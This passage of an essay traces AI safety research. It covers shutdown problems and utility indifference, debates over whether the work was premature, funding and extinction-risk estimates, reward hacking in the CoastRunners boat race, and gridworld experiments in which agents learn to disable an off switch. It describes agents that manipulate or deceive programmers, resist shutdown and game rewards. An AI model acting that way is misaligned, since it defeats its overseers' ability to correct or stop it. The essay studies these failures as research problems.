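When shutting down is worth 20, the agent tries to get itself shut down. If it can't reach the button, it may do something harmful to make the programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends machines of this kind and argues that this manipulation problem is not so serious, because an AI that wants to shut down and has access to its own off-button will press it. On this view, a machine that learned to escape human control would turn itself off instead of hurting anyone.

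When both outcomes are worth 9, the agent leaves the button alone, because interfering in either direction would lose it a point. The payoff doesn't have to be exactly 9. With these numbers, anything between 7 and 11 works, because the agent would gain less than a point by interfering. A more capable agent would probably lose less by interfering, though, and if it lost only 0.1 points, the payoff would have to be between 8.8 and 9.2.

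### What still goes wrong when the values are equal

The two values may not stay equal. If the agent wins a lottery and carrying on becomes worth 30, a payoff of 9 for shutting down is too low again, so the payoff has to change with the agent's prospects. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had already explored how to make an AI indifferent to its own destruction. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, and an AI with good reason to seize the detonator or control the person.

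Soares and colleagues studied a version in which the agent receives compensation when somebody presses the button. Let U_N be its utility from ordinary work, U_S its utility from shutting down, and a its first action. After a press the agent receives U_S plus

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E means the expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected if it had carried on. The second takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent's expected utility is now E[U_N | no press, a]. It will shut down when told to, and it won't pay anything just to change the chance of a press. But it also chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the button.

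This leads to some strange behaviour. Suppose the 9 was an average, and a coin toss will make carrying on worth 18 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 9. It can instead give up 1 point to build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so carrying on without a press is worth 18 − 1 = 17, and the compensation for a press rises to 17 as well. With the arm, the agent expects 17 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm, although the coin will still land tails half the time.

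Soares and colleagues use payoffs of 10 and 0, but the reasoning is the same. Their agent might take wild gambles and have itself shut down unless the result was one of the best. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever a result was disappointing, so that the programmers would press the button.

The compensation also gives the agent no reason to make its creations obey. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when the button is pressed would lose the agent 0.01 points, while leaving this feature out would make a shutdown 1,000 points worse according to U_S. The agent leaves it out, because the compensation rises by 1,000 to cancel the loss. Another version by Armstrong avoids this failure, but agents that use it act as if they had false beliefs and can accept bad bets.

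Penalising the agent for deceiving people doesn't solve the problem either. The agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a machine with no reason to deceive anyone.

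They admitted that they had no solution. Even "shut down" is hard to define for a machine in the middle of constructing a building, because stopping a crane immediately might endanger the people below.

### How much depends on the utility maximiser

Burden and colleagues summarise the result as showing that every value for shutdown has bad consequences. But Soares and colleagues proved only that particular ways of combining the two utility functions fail, though they thought it possible that no simple combination would work.

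The proofs assume an agent that gives every outcome a number, always chooses the action with the highest expected value, and can think of disabling the button or manipulating the programmers. Soares and colleagues accepted that it is easy to make simpler machines turn off when someone presses a button. They suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, though they did not know what could replace it.

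Reinforcement learning favours policies with a high expected reward, but a trained system need not calculate expected rewards when it acts. It may just have habits that scored well in training, in which case the proofs don't directly apply to it.

However, training can produce the same behaviour without any such calculation, just as it could teach the office robot to cover its camera. A system that loses reward whenever someone presses the button can learn to block it, because blocking earns more (8 rather than 4.5 in the table's first row). If the system never encountered the button in training, it would not have been rewarded for blocking it. So a payoff that is too low can cause problems even if the system isn't a perfect maximiser. The coin-toss problem depends much more on perfect maximising, because the agent has to work out what its compensation would be in circumstances that haven't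 happened.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Many people who built AI systems thought this was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known version of the complaint in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried about people losing their jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he made the comparison again a year later.

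The computer scientist Michael Littman agreed that there was nothing useful to do. He did not object to raising awareness or exploring what might happen, but he compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes this comparison and replies that AI safety researchers have since published a great deal. However, the number of papers does not show that they will help anyone control a superintelligence.

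Bengio's early view was milder. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that AI systems learned slowly from millions of examples and improved only in very specialised ways. He was more concerned about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment, though he agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences. In 2023 he explained that he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from the systems of the time, so designing safety mechanisms for it seemed hard.

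Russell replied to Ng that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He compared this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

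This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is too distant to matter, but a weaker one to Ng's remark about not knowing how to work on it. Engineers facing an asteroid would know its size and path and could calculate how hard to push it, whereas in 2015 nobody could say anything so definite about a superintelligence.

After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio changed his mind about the timing and estimated with 90 per cent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He also thought GPT-4's progress had probably come from more computing power and longer training, without a fundamental change in design. If he was right, the systems of 2015 offered better clues to later designs than he had assumed. But those clues were in neural networks, while MIRI was mostly studying idealised agents.

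### A framework that kept changing

Some people who took the risk seriously doubted that early research would stay useful. They argued that safety measures would have to fit the way advanced AI was built, so most of the useful work would happen once the systems existed. They also pointed out that researchers had once thought it safe to assume that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function, and that its first priority would be to make itself more intelligent. These assumptions led researchers to study how a machine could rewrite itself without changing its goals. Within a few years, many in the field had dropped one or both assumptions, or decided that other problems were more urgent.

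Soares and colleagues wrote that their way of posing the problem, as a matter of combining two utility functions, would quite likely look nothing like the one researchers would eventually use. But they expected the underlying difficulty to remain: an intelligent agent whose goals differ from its programmers' will have a reason to deceive them.

Others in the field replied that a discarded idea can still be useful, since researchers may have to work with an assumption for a while before they see its flaws. This is plausible, but the same argument could defend almost any abandoned line of research. Yudkowsky and Soares were harsher about their own work, and later concluded that their attempts at alignment research had failed.

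## 2014 to 2024: the money, institutions and estimates that put AI first

The first large grants for research on superintelligence arrived in 2015, when many computer scientists still thought it was too early to study. Over the next decade the research grew from a few small institutes into a well-funded field. By 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

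### From a newspaper article to the first grants

In May 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warned about superhuman AI in an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The title refers to a film then in cinemas. They wrote that people would probably prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, but were doing little to prepare for AI. They also complained that there was little serious research on the risk outside four non-profit institutes: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the new Future of Life Institute in Boston.

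The authors had ties to these institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board (Moss 2014), and Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute.

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought people who build AI together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's statements without permission, so that people could talk candidly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, CSER and the institute, paid for the conference.

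An open letter followed, which more than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 11,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) contains the text, which is mild. The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, but a longer attached document raised the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

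The letter's mildness helped people who disagreed with each other to sign it. Etzioni signed, although he thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. So did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who played down the danger. Rees also signed. In 2003 he had compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, but he had since co-founded CSER. The signatures show that many AI researchers now considered AI safety a respectable subject, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

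CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that Elon Musk, one of its advisers, had given $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The Future of Life Institute planned to distribute about $6 million of his donation in a first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000.

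Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. It kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. One grant went to MIRI for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but many of the others dealt with more immediate problems. Three teams were studying how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, and another was studying the economic effects of AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of AI weapons and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre.

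### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy made a much larger commitment the following year. Its money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On 6 May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called this a bigger "bet" than the organisation was placing on any other focus area that year, though mainly of senior staff's time, since he wasn't sure there would be much to fund yet.

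Open Philanthropy judged causes by three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little other people are doing about it, and tractability is how much difference extra work could make. Karnofsky weighed these by judgement. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, sometimes write them as a product:

good done per dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per dollar).

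The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose solving either of two problems would do equal good, but the world spends $10 million a year on the first and $1 billion on the second. An extra $1 million increases the resources for the first by 10 per cent and for the second by 0.1 per cent, so the first scores 100 times higher on neglectedness. The first is the better choice unless it is more than 100 times harder to make progress on. If nobody can make any progress on a problem, the product is zero, however important and neglected the problem is.

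Karnofsky based his case for AI's importance on the prospect of "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried that people might misuse it to develop powerful weapons, or that a system might pursue a badly specified goal and cause a global catastrophe by accident.

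Working on a problem that has a 10 per cent chance of arising has a higher expected value than working on one that certainly exists, if the stakes are more than ten times as high. But the 10 per cent was only the chance that the technology would arrive. The expected value of a grant also depended on the chance that the technology would cause a disaster and the chance that the grant would prevent it. Karnofsky doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes might be high enough to make up for all these chances together.

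He found neglectedness easier to show. Many people were making AI more capable, but only a few organisations were working mainly on the risks. Most of these organisations were connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning.

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He had put a lot of weight on the argument that early technical work would be useless because AI would change so much before it became transformative, which is close to what Ng and Littman thought. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. If transformative AI might be only 20 years away, it was more likely to resemble existing systems. He had also talked to researchers about technical problems that he now thought were worth working on in any case.

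One of these problems, much like the office robot's covered camera, was that a capable system might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then stop anyone from repairing it. Karnofsky thought people could start working on this immediately, and in June he added a link to the newly published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

He also argued that grants could be worthwhile even if the research they funded proved useless, because they would increase the number of people who understood the subject. This is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the tractability criterion hard to fail, since almost any grant brings in more people. Having more people helps only if there is eventually useful work for them to do.

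Funding grew quickly. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for the Future of Humanity Institute alone, much of it conditional on hiring. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants in its AI programme.

### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance that each of the main dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of people about human extinction by 2100 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

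The tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers.

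The table compares Ord's estimates, as listed in *Toby Ord*, an online profile of him, with the median answers from the tournament.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by about 2120 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |

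Ord also gave climate change a chance of 0.1 per cent and natural pandemics 0.01 per cent. Most of the rest of his total came from other and unforeseen dangers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to take the numbers as precise, because they were meant to show only "the right order of magnitude".

AI ranks first in every column, but Ord's figure for it is about 26 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap comes from differences in what they were estimating. Ord would count an AI taking permanent control as an existential catastrophe even if people survived, but the tournament would not count that as extinction. His estimate also covers 20 more years.

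But the experts and superforecasters answered the same question and still disagreed. The organisers had expected debate to bring the two groups together, but *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the results, says that in most categories it didn't.

The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear war and a hundred times for engineered pandemics, so the disagreement seems to have a more general cause than AI specialists exaggerating their own subject. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to become experts on it, which would raise the experts' figures for every danger. The superforecasters may also have doubted that anything was likely to kill everybody.

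Their answers about smaller disasters fit this second explanation. The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent for nuclear war, 2.1 per cent for AI and 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens. Their estimates thus put nuclear war first for mass death and AI first only for extinction. The 2008 Oxford survey had shown a similar pattern. Someone who cares equally about every life lost might reasonably use the superforecasters' figures to rank nuclear war above AI, but an existential risk researcher would not.

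Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. Superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but they earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that could be answered within a few months or years. The institute has since checked the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, which had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

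Even a clear win for one side would have settled little about extinction, because under both sides' estimates humanity was almost certain to survive until 2025. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3 per cent risk of extinction from AI is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 20,000.

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a small research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Most of these researchers had not specialised in existential risk, so their answers are some evidence that the worry had spread beyond specialists. But the median shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the risk, because it can double with a change of wording.

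In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed the four biggest dangers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice* and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed.

### The 2023 statement and the closure in Oxford

In early 2023, talk of human extinction from AI could still draw laughter. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes how the White House press secretary couldn't keep a straight face when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. David Krueger, a computer scientist, wrote it in April, a month after the release of GPT-4. He also helped start the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May.

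The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had all signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction, but LeCun did not sign the statement.

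This statement is better evidence of a change of mind than the 2015 signatures, because nobody could sign it and claim to be worried only about self-driving cars. But it gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign. The company heads also had commercial interests in how people thought about AI, and other researchers complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

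Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed growing "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, so we can infer little from the closure about whether its work on AI was sound. By then other organisations were doing much of the same research.

AI had become the main subject of existential risk research, but several centres continued to work on other dangers. CSER studied engineered pandemics, environmental collapse and nuclear war as well as AI. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, published an open letter asking governments to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

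### Why AI moved to the top

The arguments about superintelligence best explain why existential risk research began turning to AI. Participants at the Oxford conference in 2008 already rated AI as one of the two most likely causes of extinction. Musk's donation came more than six years later, and language models were not yet useful. The participants were an unusual group, but they had few practical reasons to choose AI.

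The arguments are a weaker explanation for what happened after 2014, since those of Good and Omohundro had been in print since at least 2008. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the case to more people in 2014, which may have mattered a great deal. But Karnofsky had long thought the problem important and neglected. He changed his mind mainly about how soon transformative AI might arrive and whether anyone could usefully work on the problem.

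Progress in machine learning fits these later dates better. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and interest in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) grew rapidly. Before then, Krueger had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. According to an article in Pressenza, a news agency, AI risk suddenly drew attention because AI had reached many milestones that experts had recently thought were decades away. Most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

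Faster progress made the arguments about AI risk more urgent to people who already found them plausible, but many experts needed to see much more capable systems before they were persuaded. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understood deep learning as well as anybody, and all three played down the danger in the years after 2012. Bengio changed his mind only after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Critics have focused more on donors and personal connections. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that a small and unrepresentative group, with its own ideas about technology and the future, had too much influence over how people study existential risk. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues described how donors, online forums, career advice and prize competitions helped build the AI safety community and spread its ideas.

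The events of 2015 and 2016 give this explanation some support. Tallinn co-founded two of the institutes and paid for the conference. Musk advised one of those institutes and then gave $10 million to the other. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, had worked for the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, thanked the same two institutes for grants of $8,700 and $49,310. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that Open Philanthropy deliberately put great weight on the judgement of individual leaders, so one person's change of mind could move a lot of money.

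We still need to explain why these donors picked AI. Musk said that AI researchers had persuaded him, referring to the letter that came out of Tallinn's conference. The arguments seem to have reached Tallinn first, and his money then helped bring them to Musk, who was richer, but bad ideas can spread through such connections as easily as good ones.

Funding is a bigger problem for the estimates. Ord worked at an institute that took money from both Musk and Open Philanthropy, and people who thought AI was a minor risk had less reason to apply for jobs there. Agreement among researchers in such a field is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. The superforecasters, who had not built careers on existential risk, provide a partial check, and they also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. However, they had just spent months debating with the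 experts. Their estimate was also much lower, so the community may have overestimated the risk even if it was right to rank AI first.

The fourth explanation applies mainly to researchers outside this community. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many things, but getting it to do them took skill. It might follow a question with more questions, because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to help people. Companies found that they could train a model to follow instructions by using people's ratings of its answers. This alignment method made the product much easier to sell.

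Krueger mostly credits this practical usefulness for other AI researchers' interest in alignment. He remembers when students wanted to work on it and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Within a few years the professors generally accepted that there was an alignment problem, but many said it was not an existential risk. From 2021, and more so in 2022, he noticed established researchers starting to worry about extinction as well.

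This came too late to have caused Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016 or Ord's estimates, but it helps explain why AI safety grew so much in the 2020s. It also makes that growth poor evidence of agreement about extinction risk, because a company can pay hundreds of people to make a chatbot follow instructions without any of them believing that a later system might kill everyone.

### Was the field too narrow?

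One complaint is that a small circle of like-minded people made the decisions. Karnofsky worried about this in 2016, writing that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" of its closest advisers and the effective altruism community. His staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their usual circle, making a special effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive.

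This was a sensible precaution, but the result is hard to interpret. Some well-known researchers who Karnofsky suspected were very sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who talked had not spent much time thinking about the risks, so their support may have been little more than politeness. The superforecasters and the 2023 survey answer this complaint better, because they show that people outside the circle took the danger seriously, even if many thought it smaller.

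The other complaint is that the field gave too much attention to one danger. Its defenders can reply that Karnofsky was deciding where additional money would do the most good, not how the whole world should divide its spending. Governments already employed many people to work on epidemics and nuclear weapons, while almost nobody was working on AI accidents. Work on AI may also reduce other dangers, since Karnofsky also worried that people would use AI to develop weapons.

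But the neglectedness argument weakens as funding grows. A field with hundreds of grants and the support of large companies needs the next million dollars less than the field Karnofsky described in 2016. Ord warned in 2024 that funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, by contrast, had collapsed just as the danger was growing. The neglectedness test that favoured AI in 2016 therefore now gives donors a stronger reason to fund work on nuclear weapons.

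## 2015 to 2020: the case for studying failures in present systems

Andrew Ng had complained that he didn't know how to work productively on superintelligence. From 2015, several machine learning researchers answered that one could study how existing systems go wrong, because stronger systems may go wrong for the same reasons. They took the long-term danger seriously but wanted problems they could run experiments on.

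### Steinhardt's two questions

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student, asked whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether it deserves more.

He thought machine learning fell short even of ordinary engineering, because engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, but nobody could predict when a trained model would work outside its training conditions. One program that picked out names in text was 92 per cent accurate on one set of documents and 58 per cent on another that looked much the same.

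His tentative answer to the second question was also yes, at least in the long term. He listed several ways advanced AI might harm a large part of the world's population, including cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons and a capable machine that gains power while pursuing too narrow a goal. He considered each unlikely but not implausible.

Steinhardt also pointed out a difference between learning facts and learning values. A robot that wrongly predicts that a door opens inwards will walk into it, and can learn from the collision. The office robot that covers its camera gets no such correction, because it earns a perfect score for as long as the camera is covered. Steinhardt concluded that a machine's capabilities are easier to improve than its values, and he thought this would stay true whatever methods people used.

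He called the objection that such worries were premature "quite reasonable in the abstract", but he named research that people could start at once. Researchers could teach machines values instead of coding them by hand, make machines' decisions easier to follow, and prove that a program has certain properties. Much of this work would also make existing products more useful.

### Christiano's case for starting with existing methods

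This research might be wasted if advanced AI turned out to work in an entirely new way. In November 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that it might instead be "prosaic" AI, built without any new ideas about the nature of intelligence, mostly by giving existing learning methods far more computing power. He saw a better than 10 per cent chance that people would build human-level AI this way.

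Christiano argued that if prosaic AI is possible, we may already know what advanced systems will look like, so we can work on their safety now rather than wait for them to arrive, as people often suggest. He expected developers to train such systems by reinforcement learning, but nobody knew how to use it to make a machine carry out human wishes. Developers knew only how to make a machine maximise something easy to calculate, such as a company's profits.

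Christiano also gave an upper limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting to see which design succeeded. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on the design, and the likeliest design has probability p. Researchers who study that design now have a chance p of studying the right one, so their work still has value, and knowing the answer beforehand would make it at most 1/p times as valuable. The gain is at most fourfold if p is 25 per cent and tenfold if p is 10 per cent.

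This calculation assumes that researchers can make progress once they have chosen a design, which Ng had doubted. Christiano admitted that nobody could yet write code for any of the alignment proposals he found appealing. The limit is also only as accurate as the guess at p, and nobody may have thought of the successful design yet.

Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that strong evidence that alignment was impossible would be useful, because people would then know they had to agree not to build such systems.

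### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Steinhardt, Christiano, Olah and three others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the June 2016 paper that introduced the office cleaning robot. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that safety concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research.

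"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Amodei and colleagues sorted them by where the design went wrong. The designers may choose the wrong objective, or they may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may cause harm while it is still learning, or because it learned from too narrow a range of situations.

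| Source of the trouble | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover its camera |
| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Right objective, poor learning | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
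| Right objective, poor learning | Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having seen one before |

In August 2016, Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic, explained the choice of problems in a conversation with Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Amodei had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on clear recordings of unaccented Americans performed terribly on other accents or with background noise. While he was at Google, its photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. These systems could be very accurate and still fail in ways their makers had not foreseen.

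Amodei found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking, but he says in the Future of Life Institute recording *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum* that researchers should for now "stick to the kinds of systems we can build today". He thought this work would leave people better equipped to think about more advanced systems if they appeared. He wanted his own work to fall between Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's thinking about the far future and a scattered technical literature, much of it about particular applications.

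Ariel Conn, who introduced the conversation, replied to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars by saying that overpopulation is a problem on Earth too, and that if we can solve it here we won't have to worry about it later. Her reply captures the case for studying present failures, but a policy that works on a planet with air and soil might not work on one without them.

### The argument in three premises

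The argument for studying present failures as a way to make stronger systems safe has three premises:

1. Present failures share a cause with the failures people fear in stronger systems.
2. That cause persists, or gets worse, as systems become more capable.
3. Remedies that researchers test on present failures will help them prevent the later ones.

Amodei and colleagues did not set out their reasoning in this form, but they gave some support to all three.

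"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" anticipates the objection that each case of reward hacking is just one designer's mistake, rather than the result of a shared cause. It lists several causes that could catch out competent designers as well. A cleaning robot can see only part of its office, so its reward depends on an imperfect view. A good measure of success can also stop being one when it becomes the target. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. In another example, an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which brings them more clicks and therefore even larger type, until clicks are a poor measure of which adverts people find useful.

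*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases, looking particularly for what such frameworks don't adequately cover.

For the second premise, Amodei and colleagues compared reward functions to computer code, in which bugs become more likely as programs grow. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose each strategy open to an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a hack that scores better than honest work. The chance that at least one of n independent strategies is a hack is

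1 − 0.999^n.

The chance is about 1 per cent with 10 strategies, 63 per cent with 1,000 and more than 99.9 per cent with 10,000. This assumes that designers don't improve the reward as their agents improve, and that agents with more strategies aren't also better at understanding what people want. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common but had not measured it, and systematic tests came only after 2020.

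"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers less support for the third premise, that remedies carry over from weak systems to strong ones. It notes that side effects are similar across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Researchers might therefore train a general caution on many tasks and transfer it to new ones. However, this would carry a remedy from one task to another, not from a weak system to a strong one.

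### The boat race

Later in 2016, OpenAI published an example from a real system. Its researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible. The agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the route. As Krakovna and colleagues describe, it learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

Rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal is called reward shaping. It helps because an agent that earns nothing until the finish may never find out what a good move looks like. Three computer scientists had published a safe way to do it in 1999. Give every position s a value Φ(s), and reward a move from s to s′ with

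Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

These rewards add up to zero on any route that returns to its starting point, so a boat going in circles earns nothing from them. The designers reward the finish separately. With discounting, where later rewards count for less, the formula needs a small correction. Two of the three researchers behind this result were Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who later disagreed over Ng's comparison of worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

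The boat race supports the first premise, because it shows that a measurable stand-in for a goal can mislead a real learning system without anyone planning it. Designers need more than the known rule that a critic could accuse them of breaking, because that rule covers only rewards given along the way and doesn't help them choose the final reward. The agent that flipped the Lego block exploited a fault in the description of the goal itself. The second premise is that stronger agents would exploit such faults more often, and a single agent playing a single game can't show whether that is true.

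### Gridworlds and hidden scores

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind turned eight safety problems into small computer games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each game takes place on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, and the agent moves one square at a time. The agent normally loses a point per step and, in several games, gains 50 for reaching a goal.

Each game also has a second score, which the agent never sees, that measures how well the agent does what the designers want. If the visible and hidden scores differ, the game poses a "specification problem". If they are the same, it poses a "robustness problem", and the agent's only difficulty is earning the reward.

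In one game, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a longer route that involves pushing it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for this game.

| What the agent does | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box into a corner | 45 | 35 |
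| Goes round and pushes it sideways | 43 | 43 |

The longer route loses the agent two points, while the hidden score deducts 10 if a box is stuck in a corner. An agent that receives only the visible reward will take the shorter route and leave the box in the corner.

Another game simulates the shutdown button. The direct route takes 8 steps but crosses a square that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the game ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by first stepping on a button, which lengthens the route to 12 steps. If it presses the button, it always scores 38. Otherwise it scores 42 when it gets through and −100 when it doesn't, an average of −29. The agent therefore maximises its average reward by disabling the off switch, as the theorists had worked out on paper.

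Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each game. They repeated the training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn high visible rewards and low hidden scores in four of the specification games:

- They ignored whether anyone could move the box back.
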